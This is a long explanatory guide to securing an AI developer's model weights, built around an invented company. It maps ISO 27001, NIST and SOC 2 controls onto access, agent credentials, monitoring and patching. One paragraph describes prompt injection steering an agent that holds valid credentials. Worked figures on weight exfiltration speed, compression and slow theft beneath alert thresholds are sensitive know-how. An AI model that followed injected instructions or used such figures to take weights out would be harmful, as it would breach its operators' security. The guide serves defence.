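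SP 800-53 controls often cover SOC 2 requirements only in part. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* estimates how well they address each of 122 SOC 2 clauses, and the average is 65.5%. The analysis rates coverage as full for 47 clauses, substantial for 22, partial for 35 and weak for 18. These scores are expert judgements, and another team would probably score some clauses differently, but they suggest that a NIST-based programme is unlikely to satisfy SOC 2 automatically.

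The same analysis shows how a match can mislead. Criterion A1.1 requires a company to manage the processing capacity of its whole system, and one of the controls mapped to it is AU-4, which covers only storage space for audit records. A developer could therefore meet AU-4 and still run out of servers for its customers.

Even controls that cover closely related subjects can differ in strictness. Suppose Fernhill already meets 8.16 with a tool that looks for suspicious network traffic. A mapping would probably link 8.16 to AC-2(12), and Fernhill might mark the NIST control as done. But an engineer's account that copies checkpoints over an approved connection may produce no suspicious traffic. The two controls are related, but meeting 8.16 this way does not satisfy AC-2(12). Account monitoring that satisfies AC-2(12), however, will usually count towards 8.16.

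Mappings to SP 800-53 also generally refer to the whole catalogue, so a company may find a SOC 2 criterion matched to an enhancement that its own baseline doesn't contain. It should check each match against its system security plan, and write the shared control to the strictest wording and value that any of its standards or contracts require.

Companies should also be careful about advertising their mappings. EY advises them to consider whether a framework they have adopted is a commitment to customers. If Fernhill promises customers that it follows a NIST framework, its SOC 2 report might have to cover that promise.

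### Linking AI risks to existing controls

None of the three procedures lists the ways AI systems fail. Two newer frameworks are meant to fill this gap, one by pointing to existing NIST controls and the other with its own catalogue.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), published by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, starts from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It divides a system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform, the models and the data. For each threat, a table lists the relevant SP 800-53 controls for each element and describes the risk that would remain. *SAFE-AI* also identifies 100 controls that AI may affect and provides interview questions for assessors.

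Fernhill's stolen login falls under several of these threats. The "model exposure" entry recommends treating models as sensitive assets, and its controls include access enforcement (AC-3), least privilege (AC-6) and the protection of stored information (SC-28). The insider threat entry cites the ATLAS technique "Valid Accounts", which describes the attacker's method well. The controls listed in that entry include separation of duties and system monitoring (SI-4), but not AC-2(12). Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that such controls make unauthorised activity harder to carry out and easier to spot, but don't eliminate the risk.

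A company can use SAFE-AI when it selects and tailors its controls under the NIST procedure. Its threat table lists controls but doesn't fill in their blanks, so Fernhill would still have to decide what counts as unusual. The framework is written mainly for federal agencies and their assessors, and it assumes that most organisations will obtain their models from someone else. For model poisoning, where an attacker tampers with a model to make it unreliable, the table lists only the supply-chain control SR-3, which suits a buyer better than a developer that trains its own models.

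The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix with separate guidance for different kinds of AI company. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, released on 22 June 2026, addresses companies that develop, train and distribute models. It covers 18 domains, from audit to the management of staff devices. Each control has a short specification and advice on how to implement it, which refers companies to ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

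Some specifications set minimums that the general standards leave open, such as independent assessments at least once a year. The advice is less specific to AI developers than the title suggests. For several audit controls, the text for model providers repeats the text for all AI providers almost word for word. The advice specific to model providers on planning audits by risk mentions training data quality, bias, robustness and ethical compliance, but not the theft of model weights.

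A developer with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can still use the matrix directly. Clause 6.1.3 allows controls from any source, so Fernhill could add the matrix controls it finds useful to its Statement of Applicability, and its auditor could then check them along with the rest.

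## Controlling access to model weights and clusters

Access control determines who can use a system and what they can do there. Authentication checks that users are who they claim to be, usually with a password, a hardware key or a digital certificate. Authorisation determines what each user may then do, such as read a checkpoint or start a training job. Privileged accounts, such as those of administrators, can do more than ordinary ones. Anyone who can read model weights can usually copy them, so a developer needs to know exactly who can read them and by what routes.

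### What the standards require

| Subject | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A | NIST SP 800-53 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Set rules for access (5.15); manage each identity from creation to removal (5.16) | Define the allowed types of account; approve, monitor and review accounts (AC-2) | Register and authorise users before giving them credentials; remove the credentials afterwards (CC6.2) |
| Proof of identity | Control how staff receive and handle passwords and keys (5.17); use secure authentication (8.5) | Identify each user, with multi-factor authentication (IA-2); manage passwords and keys (IA-5); identify chosen devices before they connect (IA-3) | Restrict access to protected information through software and systems (CC6.1) |
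| Access rights | Grant, review, change and remove rights under the company's own policy (5.18); restrict access to information (8.3) and source code (8.4) | Enforce the approved rights (AC-3); give users only what their tasks require (AC-6) | Grant, change and remove access by role, with least privilege in mind (CC6.3) |
| Privileged access | Restrict and manage it (8.2) | Limit privileged accounts to chosen roles (AC-6(5)); review privileges (AC-6(7)) | No separate criterion |
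| Division of power | Separate conflicting duties (5.3) | Separate duties (AC-5); require two people for chosen actions (AC-3(2)) | Consider the segregation of duties (CC6.3) |

The Annex A controls are short and leave most of the detail to the company (ISO/IEC, 2022). Control 8.2 sets no limit on the number of administrators. Control 8.5 requires secure authentication without naming a method, so a company could argue that a password is enough for some systems. Control 8.4 covers source code, development tools and software libraries, which would include the programs that train a model. The weights are not source code and fall under the general rule in 8.3.

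NIST's controls are more detailed, but AC-2 alone contains ten blanks for the company to fill in, including who approves new accounts, how often it reviews accounts, and how soon account managers must be told that someone has left. The US Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025) sets out the NIST controls with the department's own values filled in. A developer that follows SP 800-53 should be able to produce a similar document.

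The remaining SOC 2 criteria in this group go beyond accounts. CC6.4 covers physical access to places such as data centres and stores of backup media. CC6.5 requires a company to make data unreadable before it stops protecting old equipment. For an AI developer, that equipment includes failed drives that may still hold checkpoints. CC6.6 covers threats from outside the system, CC6.7 the movement and removal of information, and CC6.8 unauthorised or malicious software. The criteria do not specify which technology a company must use.

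None of these clauses mentions model weights, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has rules on access to them.

### Listing every identity

Fernhill, the invented developer, starts by listing every account that can sign in to its training cluster, checkpoint storage or management plane. There are 2,600 accounts. Its 400 employees and 60 contractors have one each, and the other 2,140 are service accounts that run training jobs, make backups, collect logs or install updates.

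AC-2 covers service accounts as well as personal, shared, temporary and emergency ones. NIST suggests that companies may want to prohibit some of the riskier types, such as shared accounts, which make it hard to hold anyone accountable.

A developer can give every program its own account or let many programs share a few. Sharing saves time when researchers start new jobs every day. But if the key to a shared account leaks, engineers can't tell which program leaked it, and replacing the key may interrupt every job that uses it. Fernhill gives each type of job its own account and names a human owner for each.

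The list also has to show who can change each program, because a researcher without permission to read checkpoints could still copy them by editing a job that runs under the training account. Fernhill therefore allows the training account to run only code that a second engineer has approved.

### Granting access by role

Least privilege means giving each user only the access their work requires. In practice, companies define roles, such as "training engineer" or "storage administrator", attach permissions to each role and assign people to roles.

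The hardest decision is how much access to give researchers. Letting all 120 of Fernhill's researchers read every checkpoint would be the quickest arrangement, because whoever is awake when a run fails at night could look into it without asking anyone. But a thief would then need to compromise only one researcher's laptop to gain the same access.

Fernhill instead lets 14 people read checkpoints. The other researchers send their experiments to an internal service that runs the model and returns the results without giving them access to the checkpoint file. This works well for testing how a model answers questions, but less well for research on a model's internal workings, which needs data that the service may not provide. Fernhill therefore has to keep extending the service or make researchers wait.

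One compromise is to give a researcher who needs a checkpoint for a project temporary access to it, which expires after two weeks unless the head of training renews it. ISMS.online's *Purpose of Control 8.2*, a vendor's summary of the guidance on privileged access, also recommends expiry dates and tightly controlled time windows.

A company needs to decide separately whether contractors can have privileged access. AC-6(6) prohibits such access by people outside the organisation, but NIST counts contractors and guest researchers as insiders if the company gives them the same status as employees. A company can therefore meet this control and still have many administrators who work for someone else.

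### Requiring strong authentication

Fernhill already requires a hardware key as well as a password. A code sent to a phone would be cheaper, but a fake sign-in page can capture the code along with the password. A modern hardware key checks the website's identity, so it won't give a fake page a usable response.

After someone signs in, the system usually gives their computer a token, a temporary digital pass. A thief who copies the token doesn't need the password or the key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those that programs use to call an API.

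Tokens that expire quickly are less useful to a thief, but researchers who have to sign in every hour will look for ways around the rule. Fernhill lets an ordinary session last one working day and asks for the hardware key again before any privileged action.

It can also check the device. IA-3 requires a company to identify and authenticate devices before they connect, but the company chooses which devices. Fernhill enters "company laptops and cluster servers", so a thief can no longer use a stolen login from their own computer but can still use it from a researcher's laptop they have infected.

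*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft overlay meant to protect AI systems against the most capable states, fills the same blank with AI accelerators. Each chip would have to prove its identity cryptographically to the others before exchanging data with them, and would also have to be able to prove which firmware it is running. This would make it much harder to slip an impostor device into a training run.

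### Requiring two people for the most sensitive actions

Separation of duties splits a task so that no one person controls all of it. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, explains under AC-5 that security staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. Otherwise, an administrator could grant themselves access and tamper with the record of it. Dual authorization, covered in AC-3(2), is stricter because two people must approve the same action before the system carries it out.

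AC-3(2) leaves the choice of actions to the company. If Fernhill required two people for every read of a checkpoint, training would stop, since programs read checkpoints all day. If it required them only for deleting the whole cluster, the control would do nothing against theft. Fernhill chooses five actions:

- copying weights out of the cluster
- adding anyone to the list of people who may read checkpoints
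- restoring a checkpoint from backup
- changing who can use the encryption keys
- switching off logging or the two-person rule itself

The last item matters because an administrator who can single-handedly disable the dual-authorization rule can then do everything else alone. Thiergart and colleagues recommend enforcing dual authorization technically, either with an approval system or by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. When the action involves weights, they also require at least one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

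Two people can still conspire, and NIST suggests rotating the role of approver to make this harder. A more common problem is probably that the second person approves everything without looking. Fernhill therefore requires each request to state the checkpoint, its destination and the reason for moving it, and the approver has to come from another team.

The main argument against a two-person rule is that it may prolong an outage of very expensive chips if storage fails at night and only one engineer can be reached. Many companies keep a "break glass" account that one person can use immediately in an emergency. At Fernhill, using this account alerts the head of security, and someone else reviews every action the next day. Because the account is an obvious target for a thief, Fernhill lets it restart machines and repair storage but not copy weights out of the cluster.

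### Reviewing and removing rights

An access review compares the access people have with the access they need. Each company decides how often to hold one. Frequent reviews take up managers' time, and a manager who has to approve 300 lines every month soon stops reading them. Fernhill reviews access to weights and administrator roles every quarter and all other access once a year.

Removing access should not have to wait for a review. People who change teams are harder to handle than people who leave, because the personnel department knows a leaver's last day. An engineer who moves from training to sales support may keep the old access for a while to help a successor, and then nobody remembers to remove it. HiComply, another compliance vendor, advises updating a person's access when their role changes, as part of its guidance on control 5.18. At Fernhill, the old access expires automatically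 ten working days after the move.

Dismissals require faster action. AC-2(13) requires a company to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals within a period it sets. Fernhill closes an employee's accounts while the manager is telling them they are dismissed.

Closing an account may not stop the programs that its owner started. AC-12, which requires systems to end user sessions automatically, makes an exception for processes that a user set up to keep running. A training job can run for weeks after its author has left, with a token that still gives access to checkpoint storage. Fernhill moves such jobs to a new owner and gives them new credentials. It also replaces any shared password or service key that the person who left knew.

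### AI agents with credentials

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to take actions with limited human supervision. At an AI developer, agents may edit training code, start experiments or repair failed jobs, and they need credentials to do so.

The access clauses in the three standards are broad enough to cover AI agents, although they don't mention them. In ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A control 5.16 covers the full life cycle of identities. In NIST SP 800-53, AC-2 covers service accounts, and AC-3 applies to both users and processes acting on their behalf. An agent's account therefore needs approval, limited rights, regular reviews and a way to shut it down, just like a backup program's account.

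Some of NIST's optional enhancements suit agents particularly well. AC-6(8) prevents chosen software from running with more privileges than the person using it. Without it, a researcher who can't read checkpoints could ask an agent with wider access to read them. AC-2(11) limits when and how an account can operate, so a company could let an agent work only for the duration of one task.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A backup program does the same thing every night, so an engineer can list the permissions it needs. An agent that has to find out why a training run failed may need files that nobody thought of in advance. If its rights are narrow, it keeps stopping to ask for permission, but broad rights mean that one mistake can do a lot of damage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth,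 Fisher et al., 2026), asks how to establish least privilege in such cases but doesn't give an answer.

Prompt injection makes it more dangerous to give an AI agent broad access rights. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. Stronger authentication doesn't help, because the agent is using its own valid credentials. Narrow rights at least limit what the attacker can do.

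A developer also has to decide whose identity an agent uses. Letting it use the researcher's login is easiest, but then no one can tell from the logs whether the researcher or the agent copied a file. An agent working for an administrator would also get all the administrator's access. Booth and colleagues propose exploring ways to tell agents and humans apart and to link each agent to the user it works for. The standards they are considering include OAuth, which issues tokens with limited rights, and SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities.

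Fernhill gives each agent its own account, a human owner and a token that lasts one hour. Agents can't read the weights file directly or act as approvers under the two-person rule. NIST describes dual authorization as approval by two authorised individuals, and if an agent made a request and its owner approved it, only one person would be involved.

NIST's work on agents is still at an early stage. Its concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The agency's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of them, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments. The planned project covers agents that a company runs internally, but not those from untrusted outside sources. Of its possible use cases, software development is the closest to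 an AI developer's own work.

NIST has also begun a series of blog posts on the subject, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In one post, which draws on the public comments, NIST argues that many of the identity problems with agents are decades old and advises companies to build on existing identity standards. Fixing service accounts is therefore a good way for a developer to prepare for agents.

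NIST's control overlays may eventually be more useful to assessors. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, but the only draft it offers is an outline for predictive AI. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the developer overlay would link SP 800-53 to NIST's existing advice on secure model development. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Searching for "SI agents" as well may help readers find NIST's current work on AI agents.

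NIST's 2026 work on agent identity so far includes questions for developers to consider and a list of suitable technologies, but no agent-specific requirements that an assessor could test.

### An access review with numbers

Every quarter, Fernhill's head of training checks each name on the list of people who may read checkpoints. The list has 14 names, so Fernhill tells its auditor that 14 people can reach the weights.

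A new head of security asks more broadly how many people could read the weights without anyone else's help. Her team examines three ways someone could do this.

| Route | People with this access | Not counted in an earlier row | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, through the list of checkpoint readers | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Through an administrator role | 31 | 26 | 40 |
| Through backup storage | 22 | 13 | 53 |

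The true number is 53, almost four times what Fernhill had told its auditor.

Of the 31 administrators, nine run the storage system and can open any file on it. Sixteen run the cluster and can read the memory of its servers, which holds the weights during training. Six manage the sign-in system and could add themselves to the list of readers, because Fernhill had a two-person rule for that list in its policy but had never enforced it in software.

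The quarterly review missed these people because they are not on the list that the head of training checks. Their access comes from roles in other systems, and the role names refer to machines rather than weights. The head of infrastructure reviews the administrators separately, but he asks whether each person still needs to run the cluster. They usually do, and nobody asks whether they also need read access to the weights.

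The backup route is even easier to overlook. Every night, a program copies the latest checkpoint to a separate storage system, but not the permissions on the original. Another team runs this system and thinks of it as protection against data loss. Control 8.13 in Annex A reinforces this view because it requires companies to maintain and test backups but doesn't specify who can read them. Fernhill's block on large copies covers only the main storage, so it doesn't protect the backups.

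The head of security removes five people from the direct list, two who have changed teams and three who haven't opened a checkpoint for six months, which leaves nine. Fernhill then encrypts its checkpoints and keeps the keys in a separate system that requires two people for any change. The storage administrators and backup staff can still move the files but can no longer read them. The software now also enforces the two-person rule for the list of readers, so the six sign-in administrators can't add themselves.

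Encryption doesn't stop the 16 cluster administrators from accessing the weights, because the servers have to decrypt the weights to use them. Fernhill reduces the number of administrators with standing access to five and has the other 11 request temporary access, which a second person must approve. Two of the five are also on the direct list, so 12 people in total now have standing access. Isolated enclaves for the weights would restrict access further but cost more.

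The total of 12 is correct only once Fernhill encrypts or deletes its old backups. Copies made before the change are not encrypted, so all 22 people with access to backup storage can still read them.

The head of training carried out Fernhill's original control faithfully every quarter, and an auditor who tested it as written would have found no fault. The control's wording, "who can read checkpoints", was broad enough to cover all 53 people, but everyone involved took it to mean the 14 on the list.

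### Evidence and warning signs

An assessor needs evidence that access control works from day to day, because a policy document shows only what the company intended. The table lists the evidence to ask for at each step and the signs that a control is documented but not followed.

| Step | Evidence to request | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Listing identities | Lists exported from the sign-in, storage, backup and management systems, with an owner for each service account and agent | Owners who have left the company; accounts that nobody can explain |
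| Granting access | The request and approval for a sample of accounts | Approvals dated after the access began; people who approved their own requests |
| Authentication | The settings that enforce hardware keys, and all exemptions | Exemptions for senior staff; "temporary" exemptions that are years old |
| Two-person approval | Records of requests, including refusals, and a live attempt by one person acting alone | Approvals within seconds; an emergency account in weekly use; an administrator who can switch off the rule alone |
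| Review | The list the reviewer saw, the decisions and proof that removals took place | Reviews that never remove anyone; a year's reviews all dated the week before the audit |
| Removal | Dates of departures and transfers from personnel records, next to the times when access ended | Accounts closed in monthly batches; no records for people who changed teams |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. For example, a small team with little turnover may go through a review without removing anyone's access. An innocent explanation is less likely when several signs appear together.

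The assessor should watch someone export the lists from the live systems. A spreadsheet prepared in advance will leave out any route the company has overlooked, as Fernhill's list of 14 did. The assessor can also ask a backup operator to restore last night's checkpoint to an empty machine and open it. If the operator can do this without a second person's approval, the company's list of people who can read the weights is incomplete.

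## Monitoring systems and fixing vulnerabilities

Access control limits who can reach the model weights, but it does not stop a thief who uses a stolen login or a software flaw. A developer therefore also has to monitor its systems and fix the flaws that attackers could exploit.

Companies use "monitoring" for three jobs. Logging records events, such as an account opening a file. Detection searches those records, or network traffic, for signs of an attack. Control checking tests whether safeguards still work.

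Suppose Fernhill's storage system logs every checkpoint read, and an alert goes to the engineer on duty when an account reads too many. Then an upgrade renames a field in the log. The system still records every read, including any theft, but the alert rule searches for the old field name and no longer fires. Fernhill will find out that the alert is broken only if someone tests it.

### What the standards require

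| Job | ISO/IEC 27001 | NIST SP 800-53 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Produce, store, protect and analyse logs (8.15) | Choose the events to log (AU-2) and the content of each record (AU-3); protect the records (AU-9) and keep them for a set period (AU-11) | No separate criterion |
| Detection | Monitor networks, systems and applications for anomalous behaviour (8.16) | Review the records for unusual activity (AU-6); monitor the system for attacks and unauthorised connections (SI-4) | Monitor systems for anomalies and analyse them (CC7.2) |
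| Control checking | Measure results, audit internally and hold management reviews (clauses 9.1 to 9.3) | Monitor continuously whether controls are effective (CA-7) | Evaluate whether controls are present and functioning (CC4.1) |
| Fixing vulnerabilities | Learn of vulnerabilities, evaluate the exposure and take measures (8.8) | Scan for vulnerabilities (RA-5); test and install fixes (SI-2) | Detect risky configuration changes and exposure to newly discovered vulnerabilities (CC7.1) |

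According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.15*, a summary of the standard's guidance on logging, a log entry should record, where applicable, the user, activity, time, device and network addresses. If Fernhill left out the addresses, an investigator could see that someone had read a checkpoint but not where the copy went.

The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 had a separate control for the logs of administrators and operators. According to ISMS.online, control 8.15 in the 2022 edition replaced it and two others, so a company that works only from the new edition might pay too little attention to administrators' actions. AU-9 in NIST SP 800-53 requires a company to protect its logs from tampering, so Fernhill sends them to a separate system that the cluster's administrators can't change.

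SI-4 has a blank for the company's monitoring objectives. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity* shows that the enhancement SI-4(4) covers inbound and outbound traffic, but the company decides what counts as unusual. A developer could enter "connections to known malicious addresses" and meet the control without looking for large data transfers to unknown addresses. SI-4 also requires a legal opinion on the monitoring, which is useful for any company that plans to record what its staff do.

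NIST uses "continuous monitoring" (CA-7) to mean checking that controls work, but the term is easy to misread as intrusion detection. Published mappings can add to the confusion. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* links CA-7 both to the clauses on audits and reviews and to control 8.16, which covers detecting unusual behaviour. A company that presents its intrusion alerts as evidence for CA-7 has not shown that anyone checks its other controls.

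### Why training clusters are hard to monitor

Most of the traffic worth inspecting in an office network passes between the company and the internet, where a firewall can read it and block what looks dangerous. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the accelerators inside. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the networks connecting them lack the kind of inspection points the general standards assume.

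Adding such points would be very difficult. Suppose Fernhill has 4,000 accelerators, each with a network link of 400 gigabits a second. Together they can send 1,600 terabits a second. Even a very fast inspection device, handling one terabit a second, could read less than a thousandth of that. Inspection also adds delay, and in a training run machines often have to wait for the slowest one.

Theft inside the cluster would be hard to recognise even if traffic could be inspected at unlimited speed. The machines legitimately send each other pieces of the model all day, so a stolen piece looks like any other.

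The management plane carries little traffic, but it reaches every server from beneath the operating system, where most security software can't monitor it. If Fernhill rents its servers from a cloud provider, the provider may also hold the management logs, and Fernhill would need a contract that gives it access to them.

### What a developer can watch instead

A training cluster is easier to monitor than an office, where people's activity is less predictable. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a study of how thieves might compress and copy a model, describes servers that hold weights as predictable and narrowly focused, which makes unusual behaviour easier to notice. Fernhill therefore monitors a few places where theft or sabotage would have to leave signs.

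| Signal | What triggers an alert at Fernhill | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound volume | More data leaving than the daily or 90-day threshold | A drive that someone carries out of the building; an exit that nobody measures |
| Administrator sessions | A session that avoids the gateway where Fernhill records commands, or that matches no approved task | An administrator who misuses an approved task |
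| Checkpoint reads | An account that reads more than one checkpoint a day outside a scheduled job | A scheduled job that someone has altered |
| Firmware changes | Firmware whose digital fingerprint isn't on the approved list | Firmware that reports a false fingerprint; a malicious update from the supplier |

Outbound volume is the most useful of these signals for detecting theft. Fernhill only has to count the data, not read it, so the method works at high speed and on encrypted traffic. The cluster also has far fewer external connections than internal ones, but Fernhill has to find every external connection, including the backup link and the one that the data centre's staff use for maintenance.

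For servers that answer customers, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends also checking that every outgoing message matches an incoming request. An intruder on the server then can't simply send data out, although a thief posing as a customer could still request it piece by piece.

### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs to transfer a model's weights is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights that takes up two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which would take about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits a second and about 185 days at one megabit a second.

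A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights first. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 reduces the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. The last column assumes that Fernhill needs 30 minutes to notice an uncompressed transfer and cut the connection.

| Outbound speed | Time for 2 terabytes | Time after compression to a quarter | Data lost in 30 minutes |
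|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Everything |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 225 gigabytes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 22.5 gigabytes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 0.2 gigabytes |

At 10 gigabits a second, a response within half an hour is too late. Fernhill could try to respond faster, but seven minutes would barely give the engineer on duty time to read the alert. It could let software cut the connection automatically, at the risk of interrupting legitimate work. It could also limit the outbound speed to give people time to respond. At 100 megabits a second, Fernhill would lose about 1% of the uncompressed file in 30 minutes.

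A limit on outbound data also helps when detection fails. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. For the same reason, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit at the boundary of the machines that hold the weights. They would base the limit on the model's size, so that stealing the weights would take longer than an attacker would accept.

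The limit has to leave room for legitimate traffic, which varies by system. Fernhill's API sends customers about a million words a second, or roughly 50 megabits. Fernhill sets the limit at 100 megabits per second to allow for busy periods. A thief who used only the spare half could copy the model in under four days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the text, because text generally compresses much better than weights do. If Fernhill compressed its text to a quarter of its size and lowered the limit in proportion, the same theft would take about 15 days.

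The training cluster needs to send out less data, so its limit can be much lower. However, a finished model has to reach the API servers, and at one megabit a second the transfer would take half a year. Thiergart and colleagues would move such large files on encrypted physical media. Fernhill instead opens a faster connection for a few hours after two people approve it. This is convenient but gives a thief a good opportunity to steal data, so someone watches the whole transfer and compares the amount sent with the size of the model.

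A daily alert can miss a slow theft. At one megabit a second, a thief would take only 10.8 gigabytes a day. If Fernhill's alert fired at 20 gigabytes a day, it would never fire during the 185 days needed to copy all the weights. Fernhill therefore adds a second threshold of 100 gigabytes over 90 days, which the thief would cross on the tenth day with about 5% of the weights. Fernhill adds up the volumes from all its sites, because a thief could take a different part of the model from each.

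The calculation also helps Fernhill choose a log retention period, which AU-11 leaves to the organization. If Fernhill kept logs for only 90 days, it would delete the record of how a 185-day theft began before the theft ended. It therefore keeps its outbound totals and checkpoint logs for two years.

### The surge in reported flaws

Intruders often get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets them do something they shouldn't. Publicly recorded flaws receive a CVE number, an identifier in a shared international catalogue. The number of new entries has more than doubled in 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

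VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. Microsoft's October release contained 1,415 vulnerability advisories, compared with about 100 a month before June, according to Cisco threat researchers' figures in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. People still have to verify the flaws and install the fixes, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* identifies this human work as the bottleneck. The CVE count has since passed that article's forecast.

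Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck knew of 1,363 exploited flaws, about 1.4% of the total, and Cornelißen reports that this share has stayed stable. The number of exploited flaws is therefore growing too, though sources disagree on how fast. Hinton reports a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, while Google found that exploitations had grown by almost 100%, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

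The low share helps a company that can't fix everything, but an AI developer should be careful with it because it counts only the attacks that someone noticed. A state that wants model weights has good reason to use a flaw quietly against a few targets, and such a flaw may never appear on any list of exploited flaws.

Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a much shorter average from the security firm Recorded Future, which fell from 72 hours to 24. The two firms probably measure different things, for example by counting from different starting points. The security firm CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks using published attack code began within 48 hours of the code's publication.

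Some open-source projects now discuss their smaller flaws in public from the start. Since 26 October, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has accepted private reports only for flaws rated high or critical. Its maintainer hopes more people will help with the rest. A company that uses curl may therefore learn of a minor flaw at the same time as attackers do, before a fix exists.

### Setting priorities and deadlines

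None of the three standards sets a deadline for fixing a flaw. Control 8.8 in ISO/IEC 27001 requires "appropriate measures". In NIST SP 800-53, SI-2 requires a company to install security updates within a period it chooses, and RA-5 lets it choose how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST's discussion of SI-2, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, says the periods may vary with the importance of the system and the severity of the flaw. In SOC 2, CC7.1 leaves both the method and the timing to the company. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the 2022 points of focus describe a process in which a company promptly identifies, tests, approves and verifies patches.

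Fernhill could set a 30-day deadline for fixing critical flaws and meet all three standards, provided its auditors found this reasonable for its risks. But 30 days would be too slow for many important flaws, because attackers quickly use published attack code.

US government rules are stricter and can serve as a model. On 10 June, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer low-risk ones. Its directive, BOD 26-04, sorts flaws by four questions:

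- Can attackers reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does the attack give partial or full control of the system?

CyberScoop reports that if a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in.

FedRAMP's rules for cloud services set similar priorities. The table shows the time limits that FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets for Class C, which corresponds roughly to the old Moderate level. Each limit runs from when the provider has evaluated the flaw.

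| Potential harm to agencies | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable from the internet | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| 4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| 3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| 2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

For Class D, the strictest class, the shortest limit is 12 hours. FedRAMP says providers "should" meet these limits. A provider can do so by reducing the danger, for example by blocking access to the affected service, and installing the full fix later. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP (2026) says the monthly scans that most Rev5 providers have relied on are insufficient.

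The same rules treat both an out-of-date description of a control and any failure in the provider's own process for finding flaws as vulnerabilities. Fernhill's broken alert would probably count as one. The provider would then have to track and correct it like a software bug, which brings control checking and patching into one process.

An AI developer shouldn't copy these priorities unchanged. Suppose Fernhill learns of a flaw in the storage software on its training cluster. The flaw gives an attacker full control, but nobody can reach the storage from the internet and no one has reported an attack. The fix can wait according to CISA's questions. But the storage holds every checkpoint, and an intruder on a researcher's laptop could reach it. Fernhill therefore adds a fifth question, whether the flaw could help someone reach or change the weights. If the answer is yes, Fernhill treats the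 flaw as urgent even if the system is internal.

### When a fix causes an outage

Fixing a vulnerability can break a working system. In November 2026, an internal network at the US National Security Agency went offline. The agency called it scheduled maintenance at the time, but the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed urgent patches for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), he told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards.

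Microsoft had a global outage the same month, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. Microsoft did not say what the fix was for, so this may not be a case of rushed security work. The outage still shows that a faulty change can run for months before it fails, longer than any realistic test would last. Former security officials have warned that pressure to patch quickly can increase the risk of downtime, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*.

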